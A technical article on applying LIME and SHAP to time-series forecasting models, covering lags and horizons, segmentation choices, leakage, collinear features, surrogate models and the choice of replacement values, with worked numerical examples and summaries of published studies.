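# Explaining time-series forecasts with LIME and SHAP: how the choice of segments affects the stability of explanations

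## Forecasting models and what LIME and SHAP report about them

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as monthly airline passengers or hourly electricity load. A forecasting model, or forecaster, predicts future values from past ones. Some forecasters are simple enough to inspect directly, because each past value has one fixed weight. Many others, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, have too many parameters to inspect this way, so a planner who wants to know why the model predicts such a high value for next July needs another method.

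LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are two popular methods for explaining a model's forecasts. Both leave the trained model unchanged. They remove parts of the input, run the model again, and turn the changes in the output into one number per part. This number is the part's *attribution*, the share of the forecast assigned to it. Both methods were developed on tables, text and images, where the parts are fairly obvious, such as columns, words or patches of similar pixels. A time series has no such obvious parts, so someone has to choose them before applying either method.

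### Input window, lag and horizon

A forecasting model usually uses only recent data. The past values it uses for one forecast are the *input window*, and the number of steps ahead it predicts is the *horizon*. The models in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) take one week of hourly electricity load and predict the 168 hourly values of the following week, so their horizons range from 1 to 168 hours.

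A *lag* is a past value, numbered by how many time steps it comes before the time being forecast. For a forecast of July 1959, lag 1 is June 1959 and lag 12 is July 1958. In *Interpreting Time Series Forecasts with LIME and SHAP*, Shukla (2025) turned a classic series of monthly airline passenger counts into a table with lags 1 to 12 in each row, and trained a tree model to forecast the next month. The rows also held *engineered features*, which are inputs computed from the series or the calendar, such as a twelve-month rolling mean and a sine and cosine encoding of the month.

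Some models forecast all future steps at once. Others forecast one step, add the result to the input as if it were an observation, and repeat. *TsSHAP* (Raykar, Jati and colleagues, 2023) explains forecasters using a surrogate model that forecasts recursively in this way. In a recursive model, a past value can affect a later forecast both directly and through the forecasts in between.

Each future step is a separate output, and LIME and SHAP explain one output at a time. A question such as "Why is next week's load so high?" therefore needs to specify an hour. Raykar and colleagues warn that the explanation at another horizon "can be quite different", and *NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) makes the same point, noting that forecasters use different lags for near-term values than for distant ones. LIME and SHAP can also explain a total or an average over several steps, as long as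 the explanation states which quantity it covers.

Much of the research on time series concerns classifiers, which assign a whole series to a category, such as a type of gesture or a class of star. For classifiers, the output being explained is usually the probability of one class. The procedure is the same as for forecasting models, but a result about classifiers may not hold for forecasting models.

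### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME is based on the idea that a complicated model may still behave simply near any one input.

1. Choose the units that the explanation will mention.
2. Draw random on/off patterns over those units. For each pattern, build an altered input in which the "on" units keep their values and the "off" units get a replacement.
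3. Run the model on every altered input and record the output.
4. Give each altered input a weight that grows with its closeness to the original.
5. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one, that predicts the recorded outputs from the on/off patterns.

The coefficients of the linear model are the attributions. Formally, LIME picks the explanation g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]².

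Here f is the model being explained, x is the original input, z is an altered input, and z′ is its on/off pattern. The weight πₓ(z) is exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and the width σ sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. The term Ω(g) penalises complicated explanations. In the original paper, it is a hard limit K on the number of units with nonzero coefficients.

In *TS-MULE*, Schlegel, Vo and colleagues (2021) applied LIME to forecasting models. They divided the input window into segments, replaced some segments with uninformative values, and used the coefficients of the fitted linear model as attributions.

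### SHAP

SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and rests on an older result about dividing the winnings of a team. Each unit of the input is a *player*. A coalition S is a set of players that keep their values while all others are absent, and v(S) is the model's output in that situation. With n players, player i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

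where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves i out. The second bracket is what i adds on joining S. The first is a probability: if the players arrive in random order, it is the chance that exactly the members of S arrive before i. An attribution in SHAP is thus a player's average contribution over all orders of arrival.

The attributions obey a sum rule, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy:

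forecast = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ.

The base value φ₀ is the expected output when nothing is known about the input, so the attributions add up exactly to the forecast minus φ₀. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one explanation of this additive form satisfies this sum rule and two other conditions. The first is that absent inputs get zero attribution. The second, consistency, is that a unit's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the unit contributes at least as much as before in every coalition.

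LIME's explanation has the same additive form, but it can violate the sum rule because its closeness weights are a rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee also found the weights that make LIME's regression return the Shapley values. These weights are largest for coalitions that are nearly full or nearly empty, whereas LIME's are largest only for those that are nearly full.

LIME and SHAP both need values to substitute for the absent parts of an input, since most models cannot run with missing values. According to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), the definition of absence is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution.

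### A forecaster with three lags

Suppose a shop sold 90 units in January, 110 in February and 120 in March, and a linear forecaster computes

next month = 10 + 0.6 · lag 1 + 0.1 · lag 2 + 0.2 · lag 3.

For April this gives 10 + 72 + 11 + 18 = 111. Any absent month takes the long-run average of 100. Three players form eight coalitions, few enough to list. The right-hand column shows a second forecaster, identical except that it adds 6 units when lag 1 and lag 2 are both above 105.

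| Months kept | Linear forecaster | With the extra rule |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 100 |
| March | 112 | 112 |
| February | 101 | 101 |
| January | 98 | 98 |
| March, February | 113 | 119 |
| March, January | 110 | 110 |
| February, January | 99 | 99 |
| all three | 111 | 117 |

In the linear column, March adds 12 whichever coalition it joins. SHAP therefore returns 12 for March, 1 for February and −2 for January. These sum to 11, the difference between the base value of 100 and the forecast of 111. Each attribution is the lag's weight times its difference from the average, for instance 0.6 · (120 − 100) for March. The base value is the forecast for a window in which every lag is average. Lundberg and Lee's corollary on linear models instead gives the equation's constant, here 10, as the base value, but 10 plus the attributions would not equal the forecast.

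With the same on/off units and no limit on complexity, LIME fits a linear function that matches all eight rows exactly, whatever their weights, so it also returns 12 for March, 1 for February and −2 for January. If the user allows only two nonzero coefficients, February drops out. With equal weights on the eight rows, the fit is then 100.5 + 12 for March − 2 for January, which gives 110.5 for the full window, compared with the model's 111.

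The extra rule widens the difference between the methods. March now adds 12 if February is absent and 18 if February is present. In the Shapley formula the empty coalition and the two-player coalition each have weight 1/3, and the single-player coalitions 1/6 each, so March gets 12/3 + 18/6 + 12/6 + 18/3 = 15. February gets 4 and January −2. The bonus of 6 is split equally between February and March, and the total is 17, as the sum rule requires. LIME with equal weights also gives 15, 4 and −2. As the user narrows the neighbourhood, the weight shifts to inputs with only one month missing, and the coefficients move towards 18, 7 and −2. These sum to 23, although the forecast is only 17 above the base, because February and March are now each credited with the whole bonus. Both sets of values are calculated correctly, but the Shapley values average over all coalitions, while LIME with a narrow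 neighbourhood describes how the forecast changes close to the actual window.

The forecast horizon affects the attributions even for the plain linear model. Run recursively, the model uses its April forecast as lag 1 and predicts 110.6 for May. March is now lag 2, but it also affects the May forecast through April, so its total weight is 0.1 + 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.46. The attributions for May are 9.2 for March, 2.6 for February and −1.2 for January. February's attribution is more than twice what it was for the April forecast, although the model and window are the same.

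Tabular LIME is the version people first meet when they feed lags into the standard software as columns of a table. It sorts each column's values into bins, four by default, and each on/off unit indicates whether a lag lies in the same bin as in the original. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) showed in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that, for a linear model, a lag's coefficient in the explanation is its weight in the model times the difference between the mean of its own bin and the average of the other bins' means. Suppose the shop's bins have boundaries at 88, 100 and 112 and means of 80, 95, 105 and 120. March lies in the top bin, so its coefficient is 0.6 · (120 − 93.3) = 16. The coefficients for February and January are 0.7 and −1.3.

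So the software reports 16 where SHAP reports 12, and it would report 16 for any March value above 112, whereas SHAP would give 7.8 for 113 and 24 for 140. At 111, just below the boundary, the binned coefficient is only 4. Garreau and von Luxburg describe the general pattern, in which the explanation stays the same while the input remains inside its bins and can change completely once it crosses a boundary. In one of their experiments, switching from four bins to five moved all ten of the explanation's coefficients for a linear model close to zero, although the model itself had not changed. These bins divide the range of values, while time-series segments divide time, but both create the same kind of problem.

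### Why single time points make poor units

Three lags are easy to handle one by one, but real input windows are longer, and each added player doubles the number of coalitions. Twelve lags have 4,096 coalitions and 24 have almost 17 million. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) treated every value in a window of 24 hours and 14 weather variables as a player, which makes 336 players and 2³³⁶ coalitions, a 102-digit number.

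Nobody runs the model on every combination of masked and unmasked values. Zhao and colleagues start from a fully masked window, restore the values one at a time in random order, record the change at each step, and average over several orders. Each order takes 337 runs of the model. Their main method attributes the forecast's squared error, which requires knowing the actual outcome, so it explains the error rather than the forecast itself. Sampling makes it practical to score single points in some settings, but it can still be slow. Hertel and colleagues timed a standard SHAP explainer on a neural forecaster of hourly load, with each input as its own player. Each explanation took 1,124 seconds on synthetic data and 484 on real data. Grouping the past load into seven players, one per day, with one more for each outside variable such as temperature, reduced the times to 7.8 and 3.5 seconds.

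Readability matters as well as speed. Ribeiro and colleagues thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to understand a prediction from hundreds of weighted features, and a week of hourly load has 168 values even without other variables.

Neighbouring points also resemble each other. Load at 3 p.m. is close to load at 2 p.m., so a method that replaces one of them with an average and leaves the other alone produces a window with a notch, which may be unlike anything in the training data. The model's response to such a window is weak evidence of how it responds to ordinary ones. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete, 2025) raises this objection to LIME's standard perturbations, which can break the dependence between successive values.

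Resemblance between neighbouring points also makes it hard to divide credit among them. Suppose a forecaster returns the higher of the last two readings, both of them 120, and a removed reading is replaced with 100. If only one reading is removed, the forecast is still 120, so a method that removes points one at a time gives neither any credit. SHAP does better because it also tests the forecast with both removed, which is 100, and it assigns 10 to each reading. If the pair is treated as one unit, it gets the full 20, which is closer to what a person would want to know. In a window where twenty neighbouring points carry much the same information, SHAP may spread the credit so thinly that no single point stands out.

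Patterns such as a cold spell, a promotion or a daily peak last for many time steps, and Schlegel and colleagues argue that replacing individual observations cannot identify them. García-García and colleagues call the economic version of this problem "fragmentation" and say that an analyst gains more from the total contribution of interest rates than from the contribution of the interest rate five months ago.

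### Segments and the question they raise

The usual remedy is to group consecutive time points into *segments*. The method removes or keeps each segment as one unit and gives it one attribution. When there are several variables, a unit can include more than one of them. In *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026), a player is a group of related variables over one segment, and the players together cover the input without overlap. *Masking* means replacing part of the input to imitate its absence. The *background* is the set of values or reference series that supplies the replacements. In the shop example, the background was the long-run average of 100.

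There are three broad ways to place the segment boundaries. *Uniform segmentation* divides the window into segments of equal length. *Data-driven segmentation* places boundaries where the series changes, without using the model. *Model-guided segmentation*, also called saliency-based, places them according to how strongly the model responds to each part of the window. All three lose some detail. If January and February form one segment in the shop example, the linear forecaster's explanation shows only their combined value of −1, not the separate values of +1 and −2.

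Explanations need to be judged on both faithfulness and stability. *Faithfulness* is how well an explanation matches what the model uses. The common test is to mask the highest-ranked parts of the input and check whether the output changes more than it does when other parts are masked. *Stability* is how little an explanation changes when something that should not matter is varied, such as the random seed used for sampling. Calling an explanation stable means little without specifying what was varied. A stable explanation can also be unfaithful. A method that named lag 1 as most important for every forecast would be perfectly stable but often wrong. The binned version of LIME is a milder case, since its explanations are stable for March values above 112 because it ignores how far above 112 they are.

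*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) describes the best choice of segmentation as an open question. The paper tested only classifiers, but the question is at least as open for forecasting models. SHAP treats each segment as a player in a cooperative game, so changing the segments changes the game. Zhao and colleagues note that the attributions of a variable's individual values do not add up to the attribution the variable gets when it is treated as one player. Some change in the attributions is therefore expected even when SHAP is computed correctly. Still, a planner who learns that last Tuesday's spike raised the forecast will expect that to remain true whether the segments are cut at midnight or at noon, so it matters how much of the explanation stays the same when only the segments change.

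## Attributing a forecast to lags and engineered features

Many forecasting models, including tree ensembles and other regression models, take a table with one row per forecast rather than the input window as a sequence. LIME and SHAP treat each column as one unit. Whoever builds the table usually chooses the columns to improve accuracy, but that choice also determines which features an explanation can include.

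### Building the table

*TSFeatLIME* (Ma, McAreavey and Liu, 2024) defines its features on the toy series 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60. If these are monthly sales, a table with three lags and two kinds of average looks like this.

| Month to forecast | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | Mean of last 3 | Mean of all earlier months | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 5 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 25 | 50 |
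| 6 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 60 |

The mean of the last three months is a rolling statistic, because its window keeps the same length and moves forward with the forecast. The mean of all earlier months is an expanding statistic. Months 1 to 3 have no row because they have no value for lag 3. Using twelve lags removes the first year of rows from a monthly series.

Calendar columns need no past values, since the forecast date is known in advance. Raykar and colleagues include the day of the week, the quarter, holidays and the fashion season. Numbering the months puts December (12) far from January (1), although they are neighbours. Encoding month m as sin(2πm/12) and cos(2πm/12) fixes this by placing the months on a circle. But neither column alone can identify every month. For example, the sine is 0.5 in both January and May, and only the cosine differs (0.87 and −0.87). Separate attributions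 for the two columns therefore split the month's contribution into two numbers that mean little by themselves.

### How leakage corrupts the forecast and the explanation

*Leakage* means that a row contains information nobody would have had when making the forecast. One misplaced index is enough. Suppose the "mean of last 3" for month 6 accidentally covers months 4, 5 and 6. It is then 50, and the target follows exactly:

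3 · 50 − lag 1 − lag 2 = 150 − 50 − 40 = 60.

The same formula works for every month of any series, so a linear model with these columns can appear to make no errors. If SHAP replaces each absent column with 35, the average of the six values, the leaking mean gets 3 · (50 − 35) = 45, lag 1 gets −15 and lag 2 gets −5. These sum to 25, the difference between the forecast of 60 and the base value of 35. The explanation is correct for this model, and a planner who believes it will conclude that strong sales last month lower the forecast. The model cannot run in live use, because month 6 has not happened yet.

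The forecast horizon can also cause leakage. A model that forecasts seven days ahead in one step cannot use lags 1 to 6, because those values are not yet known when it makes the forecast. Outside variables raise a similar problem. Raykar and colleagues assume that these variables' future values are available, which is reasonable for a planned discount. But a live system has only a forecast of the weather, so an explanation that uses the recorded temperature describes a forecast that nobody could have made at the time.

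Statistical offices revise economic figures for months or years. To check whether a model's reliance on a predictor depends on these revisions, *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) computes SHAP importances twice for a random forest that forecasts three months ahead, once with the data available at the time and once with the revised data. The paper also criticises the usual practice in macroeconomics of fitting one model to the full sample and computing SHAP values on the same sample. A feature can then rank high because the model has learned noise. Computing attributions on later rows, which the model did not train on, guards against this.

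### Tree models and the Air Passengers study

For tree ensembles, the TreeSHAP algorithm uses the branches of the trees to compute Shapley values without listing every coalition. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) applies TreeSHAP to inflation forecasts for Canada. It plots the attribution of lagged unemployment against unemployment and treats the resulting curve as the model's version of the Phillips curve, the relationship between unemployment and inflation.

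A report that uses TreeSHAP should name the version, since there is more than one. The path-dependent version needs no background data, because it weights each branch by the number of training rows that passed through it. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) warn in *shapr* that this version is meant to account for dependence between columns but is often severely biased.

Shukla's study of airline passengers applies the whole procedure to a tree model. The training rows end in December 1958, and the test set covers the 24 months of 1959 and 1960. Each row holds the lags, rolling mean and month encoding mentioned earlier, plus a rolling standard deviation. The model has 600 shallow trees and was built with XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees. Its typical error (root mean squared error) was 12.97 thousand passengers, against 13.25 thousand for a seasonal ARIMA model, a classical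 linear forecaster. Exponential smoothing, which is simpler still, had an error of 11.90 thousand.

For SHAP, Shukla averaged over 50 random column orders for each test month and replaced absent columns with their training means. Lag 12 dominated, followed by lag 1, lag 11 and the month encodings. For LIME, Shukla drew 5,000 altered rows by sampling each column independently from the training data. In the explanation for July 1959, lag 12 and the rolling mean raised the forecast most, and lag 6 lowered it slightly. Shukla reports that the explanations were stable for neighbourhood widths between 0.5 and 1 times the square root of the number of columns. The linear fits had a median R² of 0.86.

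The study also compared SHAP rankings across bootstrap samples (random resamples of the data). The average rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree exactly, was 0.78 with one global background and 0.93 with a background that reflected the season. Shukla does not state the number of samples or whether the model was retrained on each.

These figures are weak evidence because the paper's descriptions of its data are inconsistent. Its summary table gives a range of 79 to 243 thousand passengers, while the text gives 104 to 622 thousand. The correlation table is also inconsistent. It lists 0.94 at lag 1 (one month), 0.98 at lag 12 (one year) and 0.09 at lag 11, but the first two values imply a correlation of at least about 0.85 at lag 11.

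A separate study of the same series also found lag 12 important, which makes that result easier to believe. Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado (2026), in *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series*, replaced lags with predictions made either from the other lags or by the forecaster itself, and measured how much the test forecasts changed or worsened. On simulated data with true weights of 0.4, 0 and −0.5 on the first three lags, the method correctly singled out lags 1 and 3. On the airline data, their seasonal ARIMA model relied mainly on lags 1, 12 and 13, and a neural network on lags 1, 9, 12 and 13. Shukla's list also includes lags 1 and 12, but the results are not directly comparable. Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado first took logarithms and differences, so their lag 12 is a past change in passenger numbers, whereas Shukla's is a past level.

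### When columns share the same values

Rolling features overlap with the lags that go into them. Consider the forecaster

forecast = 0.5 · lag 1 + 0.5 · (mean of lags 1 to 12).

The latest value enters twice, once directly and once as a twelfth of the mean. Its total weight is therefore 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.542, but the lag 1 column shows only the direct weight of 0.5.

Suppose the latest month was 160 and the eleven months before it were all 100. The rolling mean is 105 and the forecast is 132.5. As in the shop example, each attribution is the column's weight times its distance from the background mean, a rule that *Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics* (2026) also uses for a linear model of lagged returns and trading volumes. With a background mean of 100, lag 1 gets 30 and the rolling mean gets 2.5. But the eleven older months equal the background mean, so the whole 32.5 comes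 from the latest month. Lag 1's attribution omits a larger share of that month's effect when the window is shorter. With a three-month mean, the latest month's total weight would be 0.667, and lag 1's attribution would omit a quarter of its effect.

Masking the lag 1 column alone also creates an impossible row. It sets lag 1 to 100 but leaves the rolling mean at 105, and if the table also holds lags 2 to 12, all at 100, no series could produce that combination. A linear model still gives a sensible output, but a tree ensemble may not, because no training row looked like this one. Shukla's LIME procedure creates thousands of such rows because it samples features independently, which produces rolling means that contradict the lags and also produces sine–cosine pairs that match no month.

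Changing the series and then recomputing every column from it fixes this. Replacing the latest value with 100 makes lag 1 and the rolling mean both 100, so the forecast falls to 100 and the latest month is credited with the full 32.5. The explanation then credits past months instead of columns, and a planner usually wants to know about the months.

### Collinear lags and grouped attribution

Columns can also duplicate one another when neither is calculated from the other. In a monthly series that repeats exactly every year, lags 12 and 24 are always equal, so a forecaster that returns lag 12 makes the same forecasts on every row of the series as one that returns the average of the two lags. SHAP still attributes those forecasts differently. If both lags are 150 and the background is 100 for each, SHAP attributes 50 to lag 12 and 0 to lag 24 for the first forecaster, and 25 to each lag for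 the second.

| Forecaster | Lag 12 | Lag 24 | Total for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag 12 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Average of lags 12 and 24 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 2 · lag 12 − lag 24 | 100 | −50 | 50 |

The last line adds a more extreme forecaster, which makes the same forecasts but has a negative attribution for lag 24. Each line correctly describes its own model, and only the total for the pair is the same in every line. We cannot tell from the data which model is right, and training may produce any of them.

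Lags in real data are strongly correlated (*collinear*) rather than equal, but the problem remains. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and free of ties. This is because two equally good models can rank two collinear features in opposite orders, so a ranking that stays the same for both models must contradict one of them unless it declares a tie.

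Caraker and colleagues also trained 50 XGBoost models on 30 features computed from five artificial signals, without stating whether the models predicted numbers or classes. One signal's raw value and its five-step rolling mean had a correlation of 0.996 and swapped ranks in 51% of the pairs of models, about what chance would produce. Collinearity was not the only source of instability, because features from different signals swapped ranks more often on average (13 to 14%) than features from the same signal (9%). The researchers recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. The average is more stable, but it describes a family of models, and a planner may need to explain the single model in use.

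Attribution to single lags can still work. Zhao and colleagues generated data in which one variable mattered only at lags 8 to 11 and another only at lags 16 to 19. Their estimators located both signals to within one lag. Such data favour single-lag attribution if the lags that matter carry information that their neighbours lack.

Pizarroso Gonzalo (2026) tested the unfavourable case in *Collinearity-aware Explainability for Time-series Forecasting*. The study used synthetic data, whose true drivers were known, with a random forest, an LSTM (a neural network for sequences) and a Transformer-style network. SHAP rankings of single lags changed after small refits. Attributing the forecast to blocks of lags instead raised the rank correlation between refits by up to 0.23 for tree models, and the sets of top-ranked units also overlapped more.

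A removal test supports grouping lags. Performance barely changed when a few top-ranked single lags were dropped, because their neighbours carried the same information, but it fell sharply when the whole block of lags belonging to a true driver was dropped. The test used AUROC, which measures how well a model separates two classes, so this evidence concerns a yes-or-no outcome even though the study describes its models as forecasters.

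Pizarroso Gonzalo also compared two ways of shuffling a variable to measure how much the model relies on it. Ordinary permutation shuffles individual time points and destroys the order of the series. Blocked permutation moves stretches of consecutive points, which keeps most of that order. The blocked version gave lower and more reliable estimates of reliance, and it sometimes changed the ranking of the drivers in seasonal data.

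The gain from grouping may arise partly because a few blocks are easier to rank consistently than dozens of lags. The true drivers were also known, so the blocks could be matched to them, which a practitioner with real data cannot do.

A practical check is to retrain the model several times with different random seeds. If certain lags keep swapping ranks in importance between runs, only their combined attribution is worth reporting. The sine and cosine of the month should be grouped regardless of the result. A lag and a short rolling mean that contains it should also be grouped, unless the method recomputes the mean from the altered series.

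Grouping lags is a poor choice when they have opposite effects on the forecast and the difference matters. A forecaster that extends a trend by computing 2 · lag 1 − lag 2 gives attributions of 40 and −10 if the last two months were 120 and 110 and the background is 100. The group total of 30 hides that a higher lag 2 lowers the forecast. Lag 1 and lag 12 of the passenger series should also be kept separate if the planner wants to compare recent demand with the season, provided that retraining does not change their ranking.

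Features can be grouped by meaning as well as by correlation. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) sorts its price variables into five groups that matter in theories of how firms set prices. For every horizon, it re-estimates the model with each of the 31 non-empty combinations of groups. This method needs no replacement values for absent groups, because each model is trained without them. It measures how much each group improves the accuracy of the forecasts, but doesn't explain why a trained model made a particular forecast.

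### Autoregressive models and several horizons with shapr

An autoregressive model forecasts from a weighted sum of recent values. For such models, the `explain_forecast` function in the R package shapr returns separate attributions for each step of the horizon. Most SHAP software computes *marginal* Shapley values, which fill in absent inputs without regard to the ones that remain. Jullum and colleagues favour *conditional* Shapley values, which shapr uses to account for correlated inputs. These use the expected forecast given the inputs that remain.

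In the example with lags 12 and 24, either lag determines the other, so the expected forecast is already 150 when only one of them is present. Each lag is then credited with 25 in all three forecasters in the table. Models that agree on every realistic input now have the same explanation. But lag 24 gets credit even in the forecaster that returns lag 12 and ignores everything else. Jullum and colleagues accept this because a model's output on implausible inputs has little practical relevance. Someone who wants to find out which columns a model uses, perhaps to remove one, will prefer marginal values.

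`explain_forecast` takes the series, any outside variables, the starting points, the number of lags and the horizon. Jullum and colleagues fitted a model with two lags to daily temperatures and explained forecasts for the next three days.

| Days ahead | Base value | Latest day | Day before | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.3 | −5.98 | −4.67 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 15.3 | −5.62 | −4.37 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 15.3 | −5.28 | −4.10 | 5.9 |

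Two cold days lower the forecast far below the average, and their effect shrinks as the horizon grows. The latest day accounts for about 56% of that effect at every step. The base value here is the mean of the series, but the user can choose another. If the base were the last observation, the attributions would explain why the forecast differs from one that repeats that observation.

By default, the function gives all lags of a variable a single attribution. In a second example, with wind speed as an outside variable, the attribution of past temperature changed from −8.90 one day ahead to −8.59 two days ahead, while the attribution of wind speed doubled from −1.05 to −2.11. An explanation for tomorrow would understate the role of wind the day after. The function needs values of the outside variable over the horizon, so the earlier warning about recorded weather also applies. It accepts other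 kinds of forecaster if the user writes a prediction function for them. The Python version of the package does not include the attribution function.

### Explaining a surrogate instead of the forecaster

In some forecasting systems, the component models don't share one table of input columns. For example, an ensemble may combine exponential smoothing with several neural networks, each with its own inputs. One solution is to train a simpler model, a *surrogate*, to reproduce the system's forecasts, and then explain the surrogate.

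TsSHAP, the method of Raykar and colleagues, does this in four steps.

1. Run the forecaster on longer and longer portions of the history and collect its forecasts.
2. Compute lags, rolling statistics, calendar columns and other readable features for each date.
3. Train an XGBoost model to predict the collected forecasts, not the actual values.
4. Apply TreeSHAP to the XGBoost model.

The method identified the correct main feature in the cases Raykar and colleagues could check. This was the value from 52 weeks earlier for a forecaster that repeats that value, and the mean of the last six values for a six-step moving average.

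TsSHAP's surrogate imitated complicated forecasters less accurately. Across five datasets, its average percentage error was at most 2% for a forecaster that repeats the last value. The error was 6 to 19% for Prophet, which adds up trend, seasonal and holiday effects, and 12 to 21% for an XGBoost forecaster. The surrogate is therefore least accurate where an explanation is most needed. TsSHAP also refits classical forecasters on each portion of the history, so the surrogate imitates a series of fitted models, but only the last of them makes the current forecast.

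Raykar and colleagues also tested faithfulness by perturbing the series and correlating the change in the forecast with the change in the sum of the attributions. The best average score of any forecaster was only 0.24 for global explanations, compared with 0.65 for explanations of single forecasts. By the sum rule, the attributions add up to the surrogate's forecast minus its base value, so the test mostly measures whether the surrogate's forecasts move with the original forecaster's. Even a high score would not show that the credit went to the right features.

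In *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*, Zhao and Ma (2025) used AutoGluon, which builds ensembles of forecasters automatically, to forecast 28 days of sales for 70 Walmart store departments. They trained a surrogate with LightGBM, another boosted-tree library, to match the forecasts. The match was close, though weaker for erratic series. They first rescaled each series by its own mean and standard deviation. Without this step, a product that sells 12 units a week shares a base value with one that sells 1,180, and its attributions mostly compensate for that unsuitable base value.

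To test the explanations, Zhao and Ma added an artificial price effect to the sales data. The SHAP values correlated with this effect at 0.961. This is good evidence about the direction and relative size of one simple effect, but not its absolute size, because doubling every attribution would leave the correlation unchanged. Zhao and Ma caution that the test does not cover interactions between features. They also describe retraining the surrogate on the altered data but do not mention retraining AutoGluon. If they retrained only the surrogate, the test shows only that SHAP can explain LightGBM, which was already expected.

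A surrogate can match every forecast and still rely on different inputs. If the original model uses lag 24 and the surrogate uses lag 12, their forecasts agree perfectly on a monthly series that repeats exactly every year, but the explanation attributes the forecast to the wrong lag. The explanation can include only the surrogate's input features. Zhao and Ma gave their surrogate few lags to keep the attributions from being spread too thinly, so any effect of the omitted lags is either attributed to other features or missing from the explanation.

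When the surrogate's forecast differs from the original model's, the base value and the attributions do not add up to the original's forecast. Zhao and Ma offer an optional fix, which they acknowledge has no theoretical support, that multiplies all attributions by one factor. Suppose the base value is 100, the surrogate forecasts 110 and the original forecasts 130. The attributions sum to 10 but need to sum to 30, so the fix triples each one. If the original instead forecasts 95, the factor is −0.5, and every feature that raised the surrogate's forecast now appears to lower it.

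TSFeatLIME fits a new surrogate around each forecast, as LIME does. It separates the series into a smooth trend and the deviations from it, swaps blocks of deviations to create altered series, and runs the forecaster on them. It then computes lags or rolling means from each altered series, which keeps the feature values consistent with one another. Ma and colleagues tested it on LSTM forecasts of monthly furniture sales and electricity demand. On the sales data, giving more weight to altered series closer to the original reduced the surrogate's error from 8.1% to 2.4% with lags and from 9.0% to 2.3% with rolling means. Lags and rolling means imitated the forecaster almost equally well, so accuracy alone was not enough to choose between them for the explanation.

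Ma and colleagues also asked 160 people to predict whether a forecast would rise, fall or stay the same after a change in the input. Half saw explanations, which helped participants without a computer science background (p = 0.021) but made no measurable difference to those with one (p = 0.958). The group with explanations also received written feedback after each round, which may account for some of the benefit.

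That feedback taught participants that raising a lag with a positive contribution raises the forecast. This rule works for the coefficients of a linear surrogate fitted to actual values, but not for SHAP values. In the shop example, January's attribution was −2 because its sales were below average, but its weight in the model was +0.2, so higher January sales would have raised the forecast.

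## Choosing the values that replace a removed part of the series

LIME and SHAP replace the lags or segments they mask with other values, so each attribution is a comparison between the real values and their replacements. What the attribution means therefore depends on which replacements are chosen.

Suppose a model forecasts monthly sales as 40 + 0.6 · lag 12. Lag 12 is 500, so the forecast is 340. Sales average 280 over all months and 350 over the same month in other years.

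| Replacement for lag 12 | Forecast with the replacement | Attribution | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 40 | 300 | Why is the forecast higher than if nothing had sold? |
| Overall mean (280) | 208 | 132 | Why is it higher than after an average month? |
| Same-month mean (350) | 250 | 90 | Why is it higher than is normal for the season? |

Each of the three attributions is correct for the replacement it uses. If lag 12 had been 320, they would have been 192, 24 and −18, so even the sign depends on the replacement. The same arithmetic is exact for linear forecasters used in practice. Zhao and colleagues checked it on DLinear, which adds a linear forecast of the trend to a linear forecast of the remainder. On all three datasets, the sampled attributions of the forecast matched the slope times the difference between the observed value and the replacement.

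A few recent forecasting models can run with missing values. *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) explains Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model, by marking masked load values as missing and dropping masked outside variables from the input, which requires no background data. The explanation then compares against a forecast made without that information. *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) warns that TimesFM-3, a similar model, would fill the gaps with zeros or interpolate across them, which leaks masked information. For example, interpolating in a straight line from 400 to 420 nearly restores a smooth stretch that the explanation was supposed to remove. Hertel and colleagues' SHAPformer avoids replacement values by masking inside the network.

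### Zeros, means and noise

Zero is a sensible replacement when it describes a real state, such as no discount. It is a poor replacement for blood pressure, because no patient has a reading of zero (an example from Meng, 2024, *Advancing Explainability in Multivariate Time Series Classification through Generative Models*). Zeros can also push a model towards a particular output. In *TSHAP*, Le Nguyen and Ifrim trained ROCKET, a time-series classifier, on 49 two-class datasets and gave each trained model a series of zeros. In 42 cases, the model returned a probability above 0.95 for one class, although a series that represents "no information" should produce a probability near 0.5.

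Many forecasting systems scale each input before running the model by subtracting the training mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A zero inserted after scaling represents the training mean, so lag 12 would receive 132 instead of 300. Anyone reporting a "zero" background should therefore specify whether they masked the series before or after scaling.

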